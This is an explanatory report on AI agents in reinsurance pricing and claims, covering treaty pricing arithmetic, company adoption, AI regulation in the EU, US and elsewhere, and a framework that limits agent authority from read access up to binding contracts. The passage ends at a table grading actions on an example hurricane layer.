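# AI agents in reinsurance pricing, capital and claims: testing, audit and human oversight

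## How reinsurance is priced and where AI agents come in

Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. An insurer with many home policies along one coast can pay for ordinary fires and burst pipes out of its premiums, but a single hurricane may damage thousands of those homes at once, so the insurer pays a reinsurer to cover part of the loss. The insurer that buys this cover is called the cedent. The contract is a treaty if it covers a whole portfolio of the cedent's policies, and facultative reinsurance if it covers one risk, such as a single refinery. Swiss Re, Munich Re, Hannover Re and SCOR are among the largest reinsurers. Lloyd's of London is a marketplace for insurance and reinsurance where syndicates, each with its own capital and underwriters, take shares of the same risk.

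Reinsurers employ underwriters, actuaries and claims staff to decide which treaties to accept, at what price, and which losses to pay. Much of that work is reading documents and moving figures between programs, and reinsurers have given some of it to language models. They are now starting to add AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that choose their own steps and use tools to complete a task. The harm an agent's mistake can do depends on which step the agent handles and whether a person reviews the result before it commits the company to anything.

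### What a reinsurer sells

In a quota share treaty, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of the cedent's premiums and pays the same percentage of its claims. Suppose the cedent collects $200m and cedes 30%. The reinsurer receives $60m and pays 30% of every claim. It also pays the cedent a commission towards the cost of selling and running the policies, and the two sides negotiate mostly over that commission. If the cedent has priced its policies badly, the reinsurer shares the resulting losses in proportion.

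An excess-of-loss treaty covers only the part of a loss that falls inside a layer, a band that starts at the attachment point and runs up to a limit. Take a layer of $50m above $50m. For a storm that costs the cedent an amount L, the reinsurer pays

min(max(L − $50m, 0), $50m)

A $40m storm costs the reinsurer nothing and an $80m storm costs it $30m. A $130m storm uses up the whole $50m, and the cedent bears the last $30m unless it has bought another layer on top. In most years the reinsurer pays nothing and keeps the premium.

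### From submission to claim

Job titles and the division of labour vary between companies, but a catastrophe layer like this one goes through much the same steps at any of them.

1. The cedent's broker sends a submission: the list of insured properties with their locations and values, the history of past losses, the proposed contract wording and the layers the cedent wants to buy. An underwriter decides whether the treaty is worth the work of pricing.
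2. A catastrophe analyst cleans the property list and runs it through a catastrophe model, a simulation of many possible years of disasters. If storms exhaust the layer in 300 out of 10,000 simulated years, the modelled probability of a full loss is 3% a year. The analyst decides how to fill gaps in the data (what to assume, say, about houses with no recorded roof type), and the head of modelling decides where the company departs from the model vendor's view.
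3. A pricing actuary compares the modelled result with the cedent's actual losses, settles on an expected loss and works out the technical premium, which is the price that covers expected loss, the cost of capital and expenses.
4. A portfolio manager checks what the treaty does to the company's worst years. One more Florida layer on top of many adds more than a Japanese earthquake layer would. The manager confirms or corrects the actuary's provisional charge for capital and decides whether the treaty fits under the company's limit for the region.
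5. The underwriter decides what to quote, above or below the technical premium, within a written authority. Beyond that authority a chief underwriting officer or a committee decides.
6. The cedent settles on final terms, and the broker offers them to the reinsurers it wants on the treaty. An underwriter with binding authority, the power to commit the reinsurer to a contract or a payment, signs for a share.
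7. After a storm, the cedent reports its loss through the broker. A claims manager checks the loss against the wording, for instance whether four days of flooding count as one event or two, and authorises the payment or disputes it.

The reinsurer commits itself when it signs a contract and when it agrees to pay a claim. The earlier steps are preparation, though a quote that the broker can accept as it stands is very close to a commitment.

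Underwriters make most decisions to renew or cancel treaties in the weeks before the renewal date. Treaties worth €10.2bn, or 61% of Hannover Re's traditional property and casualty treaty business, came up for renewal on 1 January 2026, according to Artemis, a news service for the reinsurance market. Hannover Re renewed €9.4bn of them and cancelled €827m. A tool that saves two days on each treaty is therefore most useful when underwriters have the least time to check it.

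### The technical premium

The usual formula, in its simplest form, is

technical premium = (expected loss + cost of capital × allocated capital) / (1 − expense ratio)

For the layer of $50m above $50m, assume that each year the layer is either untouched or a total loss, with a 3% probability of total loss. Expected loss is then 3% of $50m, or $1.5m. The reinsurer allocates $15m of capital to the treaty and its investors want 10% a year on it, which is another $1.5m. Expenses take 10% of the premium itself, so the $3.0m has to be what remains after that tenth is gone: $3.0m / 0.9 = $3.33m. Divided by the $50m limit, this gives a rate on line of 6.7%, the figure by which underwriters compare one layer with another. (Real treaties add complications, such as a further premium to restore the cover after a loss.)

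Half of the price before expenses pays for losses and half pays for capital, so an error in either estimate affects the premium. Adding either one percentage point to the loss probability or $5m to the allocated capital raises the price before expenses by $0.5m and lifts the premium to $3.89m.

The underwriter still has to decide what to quote after applying the formula. If competitors will write the layer at a 6% rate on line, the premium is $3.0m. Subtracting $0.3m for expenses and $1.5m for expected losses leaves $1.2m. That is an 8% return on $15m, below the 10% the company wanted. An underwriter may accept the lower return to keep a good client or decline to write the layer.

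Now suppose a person or program enters a 2% loss probability when the right figure is 3%. The premium drops to $2.78m and the true expected return to 6.7%. The error would be very slow to show up in the results, because a layer with a 3% chance of loss each year has a 74% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 82% for a layer with a 2% chance. Ten years without a loss are therefore almost no evidence about whether the price was right, and anyone who wants to know has to check the inputs and the calculations.

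Under Solvency II, the EU's capital regime for insurers, a company must hold at least its solvency capital requirement (SCR), the capital needed to survive one year with 99.5% probability. On its own, the example layer would need close to its full $50m, because its 3% chance of loss is well above the 0.5% chance of failure that the standard allows. The reinsurer allocates only $15m to it because a Florida hurricane, a Japanese earthquake and an Australian hailstorm rarely all happen in the same year. A company calculates its SCR with the standard formula in the rules or with its own internal model, which the supervisor must approve. Allocated capital is thus a model's output, and no later event confirms it the way a claim confirms a loss. SCOR (2026) put its available capital at 221% of the requirement at the end of September 2026 and aims to stay above 200% through 2029. The 250% in Swiss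 Re's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) is not directly comparable, because it comes from the Swiss Solvency Test, which uses the average loss in the worst 1% of years.

### Formulas, models, drafting tools and agents

Companies use the word "AI" for several things that fail in different ways.

A fixed rating formula in a spreadsheet, such as the one above, always gives the same price for the same inputs, and anyone with a calculator can reproduce it. A predictive model estimates a quantity from past data, such as the chance that a certain kind of portfolio will have a large loss. The relation between its inputs and output comes from that data, and its estimates become less accurate when new business stops resembling the old.

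A language model used for drafting produces a summary, a list of exclusions or a letter from a long treaty wording. The draft may be fluent and still get the attachment point wrong, but it has no effect until a person reads and uses it.

An agent can take several steps on one human instruction. If asked to price the example layer, it might open the submission, find that 4,000 addresses have no construction type, email the broker for the missing data, run the catastrophe model, put the result into the formula and write the quote. It decides the order of these steps itself, and whether the data are good enough to continue. If it fills the 4,000 gaps with a wrong assumption instead of asking the broker, the error carries through the model and the formula into the quote, which looks as tidy as a correct one.

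Consultants draw the boundaries in about the same places. Deloitte's *Agentic AI scale for life insurers in APAC* has a table that runs from rule-based automation through prediction and text generation to systems that plan and carry out several steps. Boston Consulting Group's *Competitive Advantage in the Agentic AI Era*, written after sessions with the leaders of 14 Asia-Pacific insurers, calls agents a "qualitative shift" from generative AI. Both firms earn fees from companies that adopt agents, but the distinction still holds up because it depends on who chooses the next step.

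An agent can have less power to commit the company than a simpler system does. In today's market, some plain formulas sell cover with nobody watching, while some sophisticated agents are only allowed to fill in forms.

### What companies had in use in 2026

Nearly all public information about adoption comes from the companies themselves, through earnings calls, press briefings and slides. These sources are good evidence that a tool exists and of what its owner wants from it, but much weaker evidence that it prices well.

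Most of the tools prepare work for a person. SCOR's in-house AI Assistant extracts key information from documents for its underwriters. *Gen AI in Underwriting*, a presentation by To (2026), describes three programs from the life and health side of Swiss Re. One summarises doctors' reports, another summarises contracts so that the company does not overpay claims, and the third, Life Guide Scout, uses Swiss Re's underwriting manual to answer questions with 94% accuracy. At that rate, an underwriter who asks it 50 questions should expect about three wrong answers. The slides put agents in a "3rd wave" still to come.

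Swiss Re has gone further in pricing. Its chief executive, Andreas Berger, told a Swiss newspaper that pricing construction insurance used to take 25 steps, 14 applications and up to three weeks, and now needs fewer than five applications, according to Insurance Business' *Swiss Re CEO bets on AI for productivity gains*. The company's underwriters help build the tools. Its teams go from rethinking a process to building a first version in 10 to 12 weeks, and usually have that version fully deployed within six months, according to Insurance Business' *AI raises the bar for reinsurance underwriting*. At that pace, a pricing tool could change twice between one January renewal and the next, while the layers it priced may take decades to show a loss.

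The most detailed figures come from AIG, an American company that mainly sells insurance directly to businesses. Its generative AI tool, AIG Assist, reads and organises submissions. Peter Zaffino, the chief executive, credited it with helping the mid-sized property business of Lexington, an AIG subsidiary, to quote 30% more submissions, cut underwriters' time to quote by 55% and bind about 40% more business, according to *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution* (Musselwhite, 2026). Lexington had by then passed 370,000 submissions, towards a goal of 500,000 by 2030, according to *AIG's Zaffino* (Insurance Journal, 2026). These figures measure speed and volume. The additional business may consist of good risks that underwriters previously lacked the time to quote, or of bad risks accepted faster, and it will take years of claims data to find out which.

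By May 2026, AIG was also testing actual AI agents. In the design Zaffino described, one agent takes in the submission and extracts the data, another compares the risk with AIG's underwriting guidelines, a third compares the price with portfolio targets, and a fourth combines their work for the underwriter. Zaffino told investors that people would be able to watch each agent and step in while it worked, and that human oversight would remain essential. Musselwhite reported that the system was in beta testing, so it belongs with the tools that prepare work, and Zaffino's figures included no results from it.

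SCOR's plans matter more for reinsurance treaties. In September 2026 its chief executive, Thierry Léger, spoke of "virtual employees" that were beginning to support underwriting decisions and might in time make them independently. An AI tool for underwriting terrorism risk was close to going live, and Léger said that SCOR sets its limits as it would for any member of staff (Mixides, 2026, *SCOR leans into AI as reinsurer warns of governance and liability challenges*). Human underwriters, however, are restrained by their memory of past mistakes and the risk of losing a bonus as well as by their limits. SCOR also plans to use AI from 1 January 2027 in property catastrophe underwriting, which makes up around 10% of its property and casualty premium, according to Insurance Day's *Scor plans AI-driven property cat push*. The AI would chiefly help decide how to spread capital between regions, a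 step where one mistake affects many treaties.

Munich Re has published more advice about AI agents than description of its own use of them. InsurTech Digital's *Munich Re and the Tech Trends Reshaping Insurtech in 2026* reports that the company's 2026 technology radar places AI agents for underwriting and customer service at "Adopt", the stage for technology it considers ready for use. The rating is a recommendation to the industry and does not show how many of Munich Re's own treaties have involved an agent.

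Systems that quote are rarer, and the best-established one predates the current wave of AI agents. Ki, a business at Lloyd's, launched in late 2020 with help from Google and University College London. Lloyd's, in *Algorithmic underwriting*, describes it as a follow-only syndicate, which takes shares of risks on terms a lead underwriter has negotiated, and says its algorithm generates quotes within minutes. Ki says that when a broker enters a risk, the system compares it with historical and market data and offers capacity at once. Jain (2026), in *Ki sees profit rise by 50% in first year as standalone company*, put the premium written through Ki in 2025 at $1.11bn, of which $905.5m went to its own syndicate and $205.5m to other companies that offer capacity on the platform. Claims and expenses came to 91.3% of premium, down from 95.2% a year earlier. Human leads negotiated the terms on that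 business, so the result reflects their judgement as well as the algorithm's choice of which leads to follow.

In March 2026 AIG and McGill and Partners, a London broker, announced an arrangement closer to an agent that commits capital. AIG analysed the broker's specialty insurance portfolio with software from Palantir, a data company, and wrote criteria under which McGill's platform can place risks with AIG in real time. Under the plan, agentic AI will manage the portfolio's performance and deploy AIG's capacity. AIG expects to take 25% of up to $1.6bn of premium, or as much as $400m, according to Insurance Journal's *AIG, McGill Announce Collaboration to Potentially Transform Subscription Market* (2026). AIG's staff set the criteria, but the article does not make clear whether any of them reviews an individual risk before AIG accepts it, which is important for judging the arrangement's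 safety.

Reports of this kind need to be checked against the original announcement. When AIG announced Syndicate 2479, a Lloyd's syndicate that was to begin with $300m of premium on 1 January 2026, it said that it had used Palantir's software to check its analysis of the portfolio and that it intended to use language-model agents in the "longer term". A few months later, Insurance Business' *AIG and McGill partner on AI-driven follow underwriting deal* described the syndicate's launch as a deployment of those agents. AIG may have moved faster than it planned, but its announcement shows only that it intended to use them.

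For some products, the only evidence comes from the companies selling them. Realytix Zero, a Munich Re product for other insurers, automates rating, quoting and binding, and the start-up Sixfold supplies it with AI agents that help with steps such as referrals, according to the partners' announcement in Reinsurance News' *Sixfold integrates with Munich Re's Realytix Zero to automate underwriting workflow*. The underwriter still adjusts the price and chooses whether to quote, bind or decline. The software company SAS and Swiss Re forecast that their joint product will raise "decisioning efficiency" by 95% and let teams review 40% more risks with the same staff. RIQ, an Abu Dhabi company founded in June 2025, is building what it calls an AI-native reinsurance platform, and Swiss Re (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding stating its intent to work with RIQ.

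Survey figures make adoption look further along than this because they count any use of generative AI. In a February 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, 80% of life and health insurers had deployed it in at least one core function (Cueto, 2026, *SCOR highlights GenAI opportunities and risks*), and a chatbot that summarises medical files would count. McKinsey's *Live take from Monte Carlo RVS*, written from the industry's annual gathering, found reinsurers replacing whole workflows with AI and judged the effort "still in its infancy".

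## Which rules apply to a reinsurer's AI agent

None of the main reinsurance centres has a law specifically for AI agents that price or manage reinsurance. An agent that quotes a hurricane layer, for example, falls mostly under general insurance rules on governance, capital and IT. Some newer rules also apply in particular cases, depending on which supervisor oversees the company that signs the contract, whether the agent's decision concerns an individual rather than a company, and whether the reinsurer keeps the system for its own use or supplies it to others.

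### The supervisor of the company that signs

Supervisors license companies, and a reinsurance group usually consists of several. If a team in Zurich builds an agent and a subsidiary in Bermuda signs the treaties the agent prices, the Bermuda supervisor can ask the subsidiary how it controls the agent, and the Swiss supervisor can ask the parent the same question.

In the EU, national authorities supervise reinsurers. Germany's BaFin supervises Munich Re and Hannover Re, and France's ACPR supervises SCOR. They apply Solvency II, which sets rules on governance as well as capital, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has covered financial companies' IT risks since January 2025. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) works to keep their supervision consistent.

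The cedent's location usually matters less. If a Texan insurer buys cover from a reinsurer in Munich, the Texas regulator will mainly want to know whether the insurer may count that cover in its accounts. The EU's AI Act is an exception, because it also applies to companies outside the EU whose systems produce output for use there. A Bermuda reinsurer whose agent scores life insurance applicants for a French cedent can therefore come under the Act even without an office in Europe.

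### Decisions about a natural person

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and places heavy requirements on those it classes as high-risk. Its high-risk insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance, as EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) sets out.

A catastrophe treaty meets neither part of that description, because the customer is an insurer and the cover is for property. The agent prices a layer for the cedent and does not set any homeowner's premium, even if the submission lists the addresses of 50,000 homeowners. A motor quota share also falls outside the description, even if the agent looks at individual drivers, because motor insurance is neither life nor health insurance.

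Individual life cases are different. Suppose a woman applies for €5m of life cover, more than the cedent wants to carry alone, and the cedent sends her medical file to a reinsurer. The reinsurer's agent reads the file and proposes a 100% loading, which would raise her premium from the standard €6,000 a year to €12,000. A misread blood test could therefore double what she pays. The agent has assessed a natural person's risk and in effect set her price, which is the kind of decision the category covers, though the reinsurer may never have any contact with her.

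Pricing a whole life treaty is harder to classify. An agent that estimates a portfolio's mortality from age bands and past deaths is assessing a group, and the cedent still decides what each applicant pays, so the agent probably falls outside the rule. That argument is weaker if the treaty also sets the rates or acceptance rules that the cedent must apply to each applicant.

| Agent's task | Risk or price of a natural person? | Life or health? | In the high-risk category? |
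|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a hurricane layer | No | No | No |
| Reviews drivers for a motor quota share | Possibly | No | No |
| Prices a life treaty from portfolio mortality | Usually not | Yes | Probably not |
| Assesses one applicant's medical file | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Checks a health insurance claim | No, the task is claims handling | Yes | No |

The exception covers systems that do only narrow or preparatory work and pose no significant risk to people. A program that puts a doctor's report into date order for an underwriter might qualify, but one that uses the report to predict the applicant's health almost certainly does not. Systems that profile people never qualify, and profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's health. A supplier that relies on the exception has to document why.

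Under the original Act, the high-risk requirements would have applied from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones that date to 2 December 2027 for the insurance category. A life reinsurer should confirm the new date in the Official Journal before planning around it. The date does not affect property treaties. For systems outside the high-risk category, EIOPA points only to lighter duties under the Act, such as telling customers they are dealing with an AI system and promoting AI literacy among staff.

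### Systems supplied to cedents

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts its own name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. Life reinsurers have long given cedents underwriting manuals and software along with cover, so a reinsurer can be responsible for an agent it never runs.

If a reinsurer supplies an agent under its own name and a cedent uses it to assess applicants for life insurance, the reinsurer is the provider. Before the agent goes on the market, the reinsurer must have a risk management system, suitable training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logs and a design that lets people oversee the agent, and it must complete a conformity assessment. The cedent, as deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use.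 A reinsurer that builds such an agent for its own underwriters has both sets of duties. (The Act relaxes some of them for insurers, to avoid duplicating insurance law.)

A company can also become a provider without intending to. If a reinsurer buys a general document-reading agent and later uses it to price life insurance for applicants, the change of purpose makes the system high-risk and the reinsurer takes on the provider's duties, even though it wrote none of the software.

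None of this applies to software for property business, but insurers will still question the supplier. EIOPA holds insurers "ultimately responsible" for the AI systems they use, whoever built them, and expects them to get information from suppliers about a system's capabilities, limitations, and training and test data. If a supplier refuses to share this information on intellectual property grounds, EIOPA suggests contract clauses, external audits or the insurer's own testing. A cedent that uses a reinsurer's rating software will therefore ask the reinsurer much the same questions as the reinsurer asks its own AI vendors.

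### EIOPA's Opinion of August 2025

EIOPA's Opinion covers AI systems in insurance that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, a group that includes nearly everything a property reinsurer might build. It guides national supervisors in interpreting existing law and adds no new requirements.

The legal basis for a reinsurer is mainly Solvency II. Article 41 requires an effective system of governance, in proportion to the nature, scale and complexity of the business. Article 46 requires internal controls, and Article 82 requires complete, accurate and appropriate data for calculating technical provisions, the money an insurer sets aside for its obligations under existing contracts. DORA adds requirements for IT risk management, business continuity and fallback plans. EIOPA also relies on the Insurance Distribution Directive, but the articles it cites are mostly about designing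 products and treating customers fairly and have little bearing on a contract between two insurers.

A company gains little by arguing that its system is not AI. EIOPA uses the AI Act's definition, which excludes some long-established statistical methods, but it points out that insurance law already requires adequate governance of mathematical models, whatever they are called.

EIOPA asks companies to begin with an impact assessment of each AI system. Many of the criteria are about consumers: how sensitive the data are, how many customers the system affects, whether any of them are vulnerable, whether the system could lead to discrimination, and whether the law makes the insurance compulsory. An agent that prices hurricane layers would score low on almost all of these, so a company that considered only these criteria would class it as low-risk.

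The prudential criteria lead to a different answer. EIOPA wants companies to consider whether a system is part of a critical activity and how much it can affect their finances, using measures such as the number of claims or contracts, gross written premium and the solvency ratio. It also wants them to consider legal obligations, reputation and how autonomously the system can act.

A hypothetical reinsurer has €2bn of annual premium, €5bn of available capital and an SCR of €2.5bn, giving it a solvency ratio of 200%. One of its agents files incoming submissions. Another prepares prices for catastrophe treaties that bring in €400m, a fifth of the premium. If the pricing agent drops a batch of coastal properties from the exposure data and the true SCR is €2.75bn, the board believes the solvency ratio is 200% when it is actually 182%. A misfiled submission takes someone an afternoon to fix. The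 pricing agent therefore needs a full assessment and the filing agent a short one, although neither deals with consumers. EIOPA gives no thresholds in euros or percentage points, so the company has to choose its own and be able to defend them.

The company then develops measures in proportion to the impact. EIOPA sorts them into six areas: fairness; data governance; record keeping; explainability; human oversight; and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

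Fairness is the least relevant requirement for a property treaty. Data governance matters a great deal because EIOPA applies the same quality standards to third-party data, and nearly everything in a submission comes from the cedent or its broker. EIOPA also expects a company to keep records that let it reproduce and trace its results, and provides an example of what to document in an annex.

Nobody can fully explain how an agent built on a language model arrived at a sentence. EIOPA accepts this for systems that process text or images if there is no suitable alternative, and allows a company to compensate with stronger guardrails and more human oversight. This is sensible, but it makes the human reviewer responsible for catching problems that an explanation might have revealed. The exception doesn't cover a company that lets a language model do the arithmetic, because a rating formula is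 a suitable alternative and its output is easy to explain.

On human oversight, EIOPA makes the board responsible for the overall use of AI and requires its members to know enough about how the company uses it. The actuarial function controls systems within its own field, such as those that help calculate technical provisions. On accuracy and security, EIOPA asks for performance measures throughout a system's life, protection against data tampering, and tests of a system's connections to other AI systems. These connection tests matter a good deal in a design such as AIG's, where one agent extracts data and others use it. Each agent can pass its own test and the chain can still fail, for instance if the first reports limits in thousands of dollars and the second reads them as dollars.

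EIOPA plans to look at how national supervisors are applying its Opinion on AI governance and risk management from August 2027, two years after publication. Until then, BaFin and the ACPR may well expect different amounts of evidence for similar agents.

### The United States

American states regulate insurance, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC drafts model texts, which have legal effect only if a state adopts them. In December 2023 it adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and by 2025 roughly half the states had issued it. Under the bulletin, decisions that an insurer makes or supports with AI must comply with existing insurance laws. Regulators also expect each insurer to have a written programme, proportionate to the risk, for governing its AI systems, including those it buys from vendors.

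The bulletin gave examiners no standard way to check whether a company did what its programme described. To fill that gap, the NAIC developed a set of questionnaires called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. The working group has since renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. The article stresses that the supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

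Version 5.0, which NAIC (2026) circulated for a meeting on 31 August, has four exhibits. In Exhibit A, a company reports how many AI systems it has in each area of business and provides an inventory of models. Exhibit B covers the governance programme, either as a narrative or as a checklist. Exhibit C covers individual high-risk models, including their limitations, how the company validated them and when it last tested them. Exhibit D covers the data they use. A regulator can begin with Exhibit A and stop there if the company uses little AI.

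Exhibit A has a row for reinsurance, and its columns separate models that directly affect consumers from models with a material financial impact. An agent that prices hurricane layers belongs in the financial columns, under "Generative/Agentic AI". The form does not define the reinsurance row, and most of its questions suit insurers that sell to the public, which mainly buy reinsurance. A reinsurer may therefore need to ask whether to enter its pricing agent in that row or under underwriting.

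Three of the definitions matter to anyone filling in the form. Agentic AI means systems that can pursue objectives over several steps without human input at each one, which would include an agent that stops for approval only at the end. Inherent risk means the risk before any controls, so if an underwriter signs every quote, the company still has to rate the agent as if nobody were checking, and then describe the check. The NAIC also counts generalized linear models, a standard statistical technique in pricing, as machine learning, and gives them their own columns. A reinsurer might therefore list the same pricing model in its AI inventory in Wisconsin but not in Munich.

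Exhibit C divides systems into those that support a decision with information, those that augment it by suggesting an answer, and those that automate it. An agent that summarises treaty wordings supports a decision, one that proposes a price augments it, and one that sends a binding quote with no human involved automates it. In the narrative version of Exhibit B, regulators also ask how the company assesses an AI system's autonomy and whether its actions are reversible. A reinsurer can freely withdraw a draft quote but usually not a signed treaty.

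Twelve states began a pilot of the NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used its questionnaires in examinations already planned, and others sent them out separately. In *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, the law firm Foley & Lardner advised companies to treat a request as the early stage of an examination, make an inventory of their AI and secure protection for trade secrets. This is also good advice for companies outside the pilot, because the inventory takes the longest and every other answer depends on it.

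The pilot was to run through September, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The working group planned to circulate a sixth version in October and consider a seventh for adoption at the Fall National Meeting, where its session is listed for 16 November in NAIC's *2026 Charges*. This timetable doesn't show whether the commissioners adopted the supplement. Regulators can add or change questions whether or not it was adopted, so a company that receives a request should answer the version its regulator sends.

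California's insurance department has separately asked insurers to complete a survey on their use of AI, their governance and their vendors by 30 December 2026, and planned a public workshop for 15 December, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department will use the answers to decide whether further safeguards or guidance are needed. California insurers will also have to assess how AI, climate and cyber risks could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). That requirement could matter more to reinsurers than the survey, because cedents that must examine their long-term solvency have a reason to ask how their reinsurers use AI.

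### Other reinsurance centres and the international standard

Supervisors elsewhere also rely mainly on existing insurance rules. They published some of the documents below as drafts, so a company licensed in Bermuda or Singapore should look for a final version.

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the finances of reinsurers and of the firms that manage Lloyd's syndicates, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises their conduct. Neither has a separate rulebook for AI in insurance. They apply the UK's version of Solvency II and the rules that make named senior managers accountable. The PRA's best-known principles on model risk are for banks. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happened, and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and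 on what it expects of senior managers. The guidance on senior managers would matter even to a reinsurer with no retail customers.

The Bermuda Monetary Authority supervises many of the companies that write American hurricane risk, under a capital regime that the EU recognises as equivalent to Solvency II. In July 2025 it published a discussion paper on the responsible use of AI in financial services. The authority proposed to judge companies by outcomes, in proportion to their risk, and to hold the board accountable for AI systems, including those from outside suppliers. For a Bermuda reinsurer with 40 employees that buys its pricing agent, accountability for the supplier's system will be the difficult part.

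Switzerland is outside the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its supervisor, FINMA, published guidance on AI governance and risk management in December 2024. FINMA looks for a central inventory with risk classes, good data, testing and continuous monitoring, documentation, explainable results and independent review of important applications. The Swiss government also plans legislation to implement the Council of Europe's convention on AI and aimed to have a draft for consultation by the end of 2026. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it is unlikely to change much for a property treaty.

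The Monetary Authority of Singapore has addressed AI agents more explicitly than most regulators. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and AI agents, and it took comments until 31 January 2026. Under the proposal, a company would identify its AI systems, keep an inventory and rate each system by its impact, its complexity and how much the company relies on it. An agent that a reinsurer first used for convenience would rate higher on reliance once the reinsurer could not complete its January renewals without it.

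The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) sets the Insurance Core Principles, the standards that national supervisors draw on. Its July 2025 application paper explains how those principles apply to AI and creates no new ones. The paper covers governance and accountability; robustness, safety and security; transparency and explainability; and fairness, ethics and redress. EIOPA describes its own Opinion as aligned with the IAIS's work, and the two clearly overlap. A group that organises its controls around EIOPA's six areas will have most of what the other supervisors want, though each will ask for it in a different format.

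### Whether the existing rules are enough

Insurers argue that existing rules are enough. A reinsurer must already control its underwriting, hold enough capital and keep proper records, whether a person, a spreadsheet or an agent sets the price. Insurers say separate rules for AI would duplicate these duties and need rewriting each time the technology changed. They add that a reinsurer's customers are professionals with brokers and lawyers. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a rating agency for insurers, gave this view some support in August 2026, when he told the NAIC's working group that AI does not create a separate category of risk. He said an AI error appears as underwriting, operational or legal risk, which companies already manage.

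The American objections were more practical. Trade groups heavily criticised the evaluation tool at the end of 2025, according to Hilton's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. In *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle (2025) accepted on behalf of the American Council of Life Insurers that regulators need to understand how companies use AI, but asked for a "targeted, streamlined, outcome-focused framework" that would protect confidential information. NAIC's *AI System Evaluation Tools* (2025) records that Texas and several trade groups were worried about poor coordination within the NAIC.

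Regulators gave way on much of this. They took comments and edited the draft on screen at a half-day session in December 2025, according to NAIC (2025). In version 5.0, existing examination handbooks take precedence over the supplement, companies can refer to answers they have already given to any state, and regulators can accept a company's own materiality threshold if the company explains its choice. Regulators also state in the text that they do not intend to create new requirements for governance programmes.

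Supervisors on both sides of the Atlantic therefore agree with the industry that the existing duties apply. They disagree about whether to leave companies to work out what those duties mean for AI. EIOPA (2025) calls the existing principles broad and technologically neutral, and says it is interpreting them because AI systems were "either non-existent or not widely used" when legislators approved them. The meaning of "effective internal control" was settled when an underwriter with a known authority signed each quote, but it is not yet settled for an agent that can email a broker, run a catastrophe model and revise a price 200 times in a night.

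The supervisors have the stronger argument in reinsurance. An "outcome-focused" framework works where outcomes arrive quickly, as in motor insurance, where a company sees thousands of claims a year. But a catastrophe layer will probably go ten years without a loss whether its price was right or wrong. A supervisor who waited for outcomes would learn almost nothing about the agent that priced the layer, so supervisors have to look at the agent's inputs, tests and controls.

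Imsirovic told the same meeting that the answer he hears most consistently from insurers is that a human is in the loop. He said he hears this mostly in conversation and has seen little documentation of it. He also said that agentic AI was still mostly in early pilots, which gives companies some time to write down what the human in the loop is supposed to do.

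## Setting the limits of what an agent may do alone

A reinsurer needs a list of everything the agent can do before it can write down what the human in the loop does. The list should come from the agent's tools and logins, because a description of its intended job will leave things out. For example, an agent meant only for pricing can write to any broker in the market if it has access to the company's email.

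### Grading each action

The company then grades every action on the list by its size, its reversibility and the speed of discovery. Size is the most that one wrong action could cost. Reversibility depends on whether the company can undo the action alone, needs someone else's consent, or cannot undo it at all. Speed of discovery is how long an error would last if nobody went looking for it. The three combine roughly like this:

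possible loss = cost of one error × errors per day × days until discovery

An agent that makes a $2,000 error 15 times a day loses the company $30,000 if someone notices the next day, and $1.8m if nobody notices for 60 working days.

EIOPA's impact criteria apply to a whole system, but one system can contain both harmless and dangerous actions, so limits have to be set for each action. Krantz, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, argues that insurers have moved from asking whether a human should approve a decision to asking what boundaries an agent should work within. His framework has seven dimensions, including reversibility, regulatory exposure and the company's experience with AI. Experience is a reason to give an agent more authority sooner, but it does not change the loss from a wrong $50m quote.

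Each action then gets one of four levels of authority.

1. Read: the agent may open documents, query data and run calculations, and the results stay in its own workspace.
2. Recommend: the agent may put a proposal to a colleague, who has to enter it before it affects anything.
3. Quote subject to approval: the agent may prepare a complete quote, email or payment, and the system holds it until a named person releases it.
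4. Bind: the agent's action takes effect without anyone reviewing it first. This includes sending a quote that the broker can accept as it stands.

Some companies let an agent send brokers an "indication" that is not open to acceptance, and count this as the third level. This control is weaker because the broker may pass the figure to the cedent, and the underwriter will then find it awkward to change.

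### The example treaty

Take the layer of $50m above $50m, and assume that the reinsurer writes all of it.

| Action | Cost of one error | Can the reinsurer undo it? | Discovery without a check | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the submission and run the catastrophe model | Some computing time | Yes | Same day | Read |
| Ask the broker for missing data | Possible leak of confidential data | No | Days | Quote subject to approval |
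| Fill in 4,000 missing construction types | Over $0.5m a year if the loss probability comes out at 2% instead of 3% | Until the broker accepts a quote | Ten years or more | Recommend |
| Propose the technical premium | The same | Until the broker accepts a quote | Ten years or more | Recommend |
| Send the quote | Up to $50m | Until the broker accepts it | Ten years or more | Quote subject to approval |
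| Sign the contract | Up to $50m | Only if the cedent agrees | Ten years or more | None |
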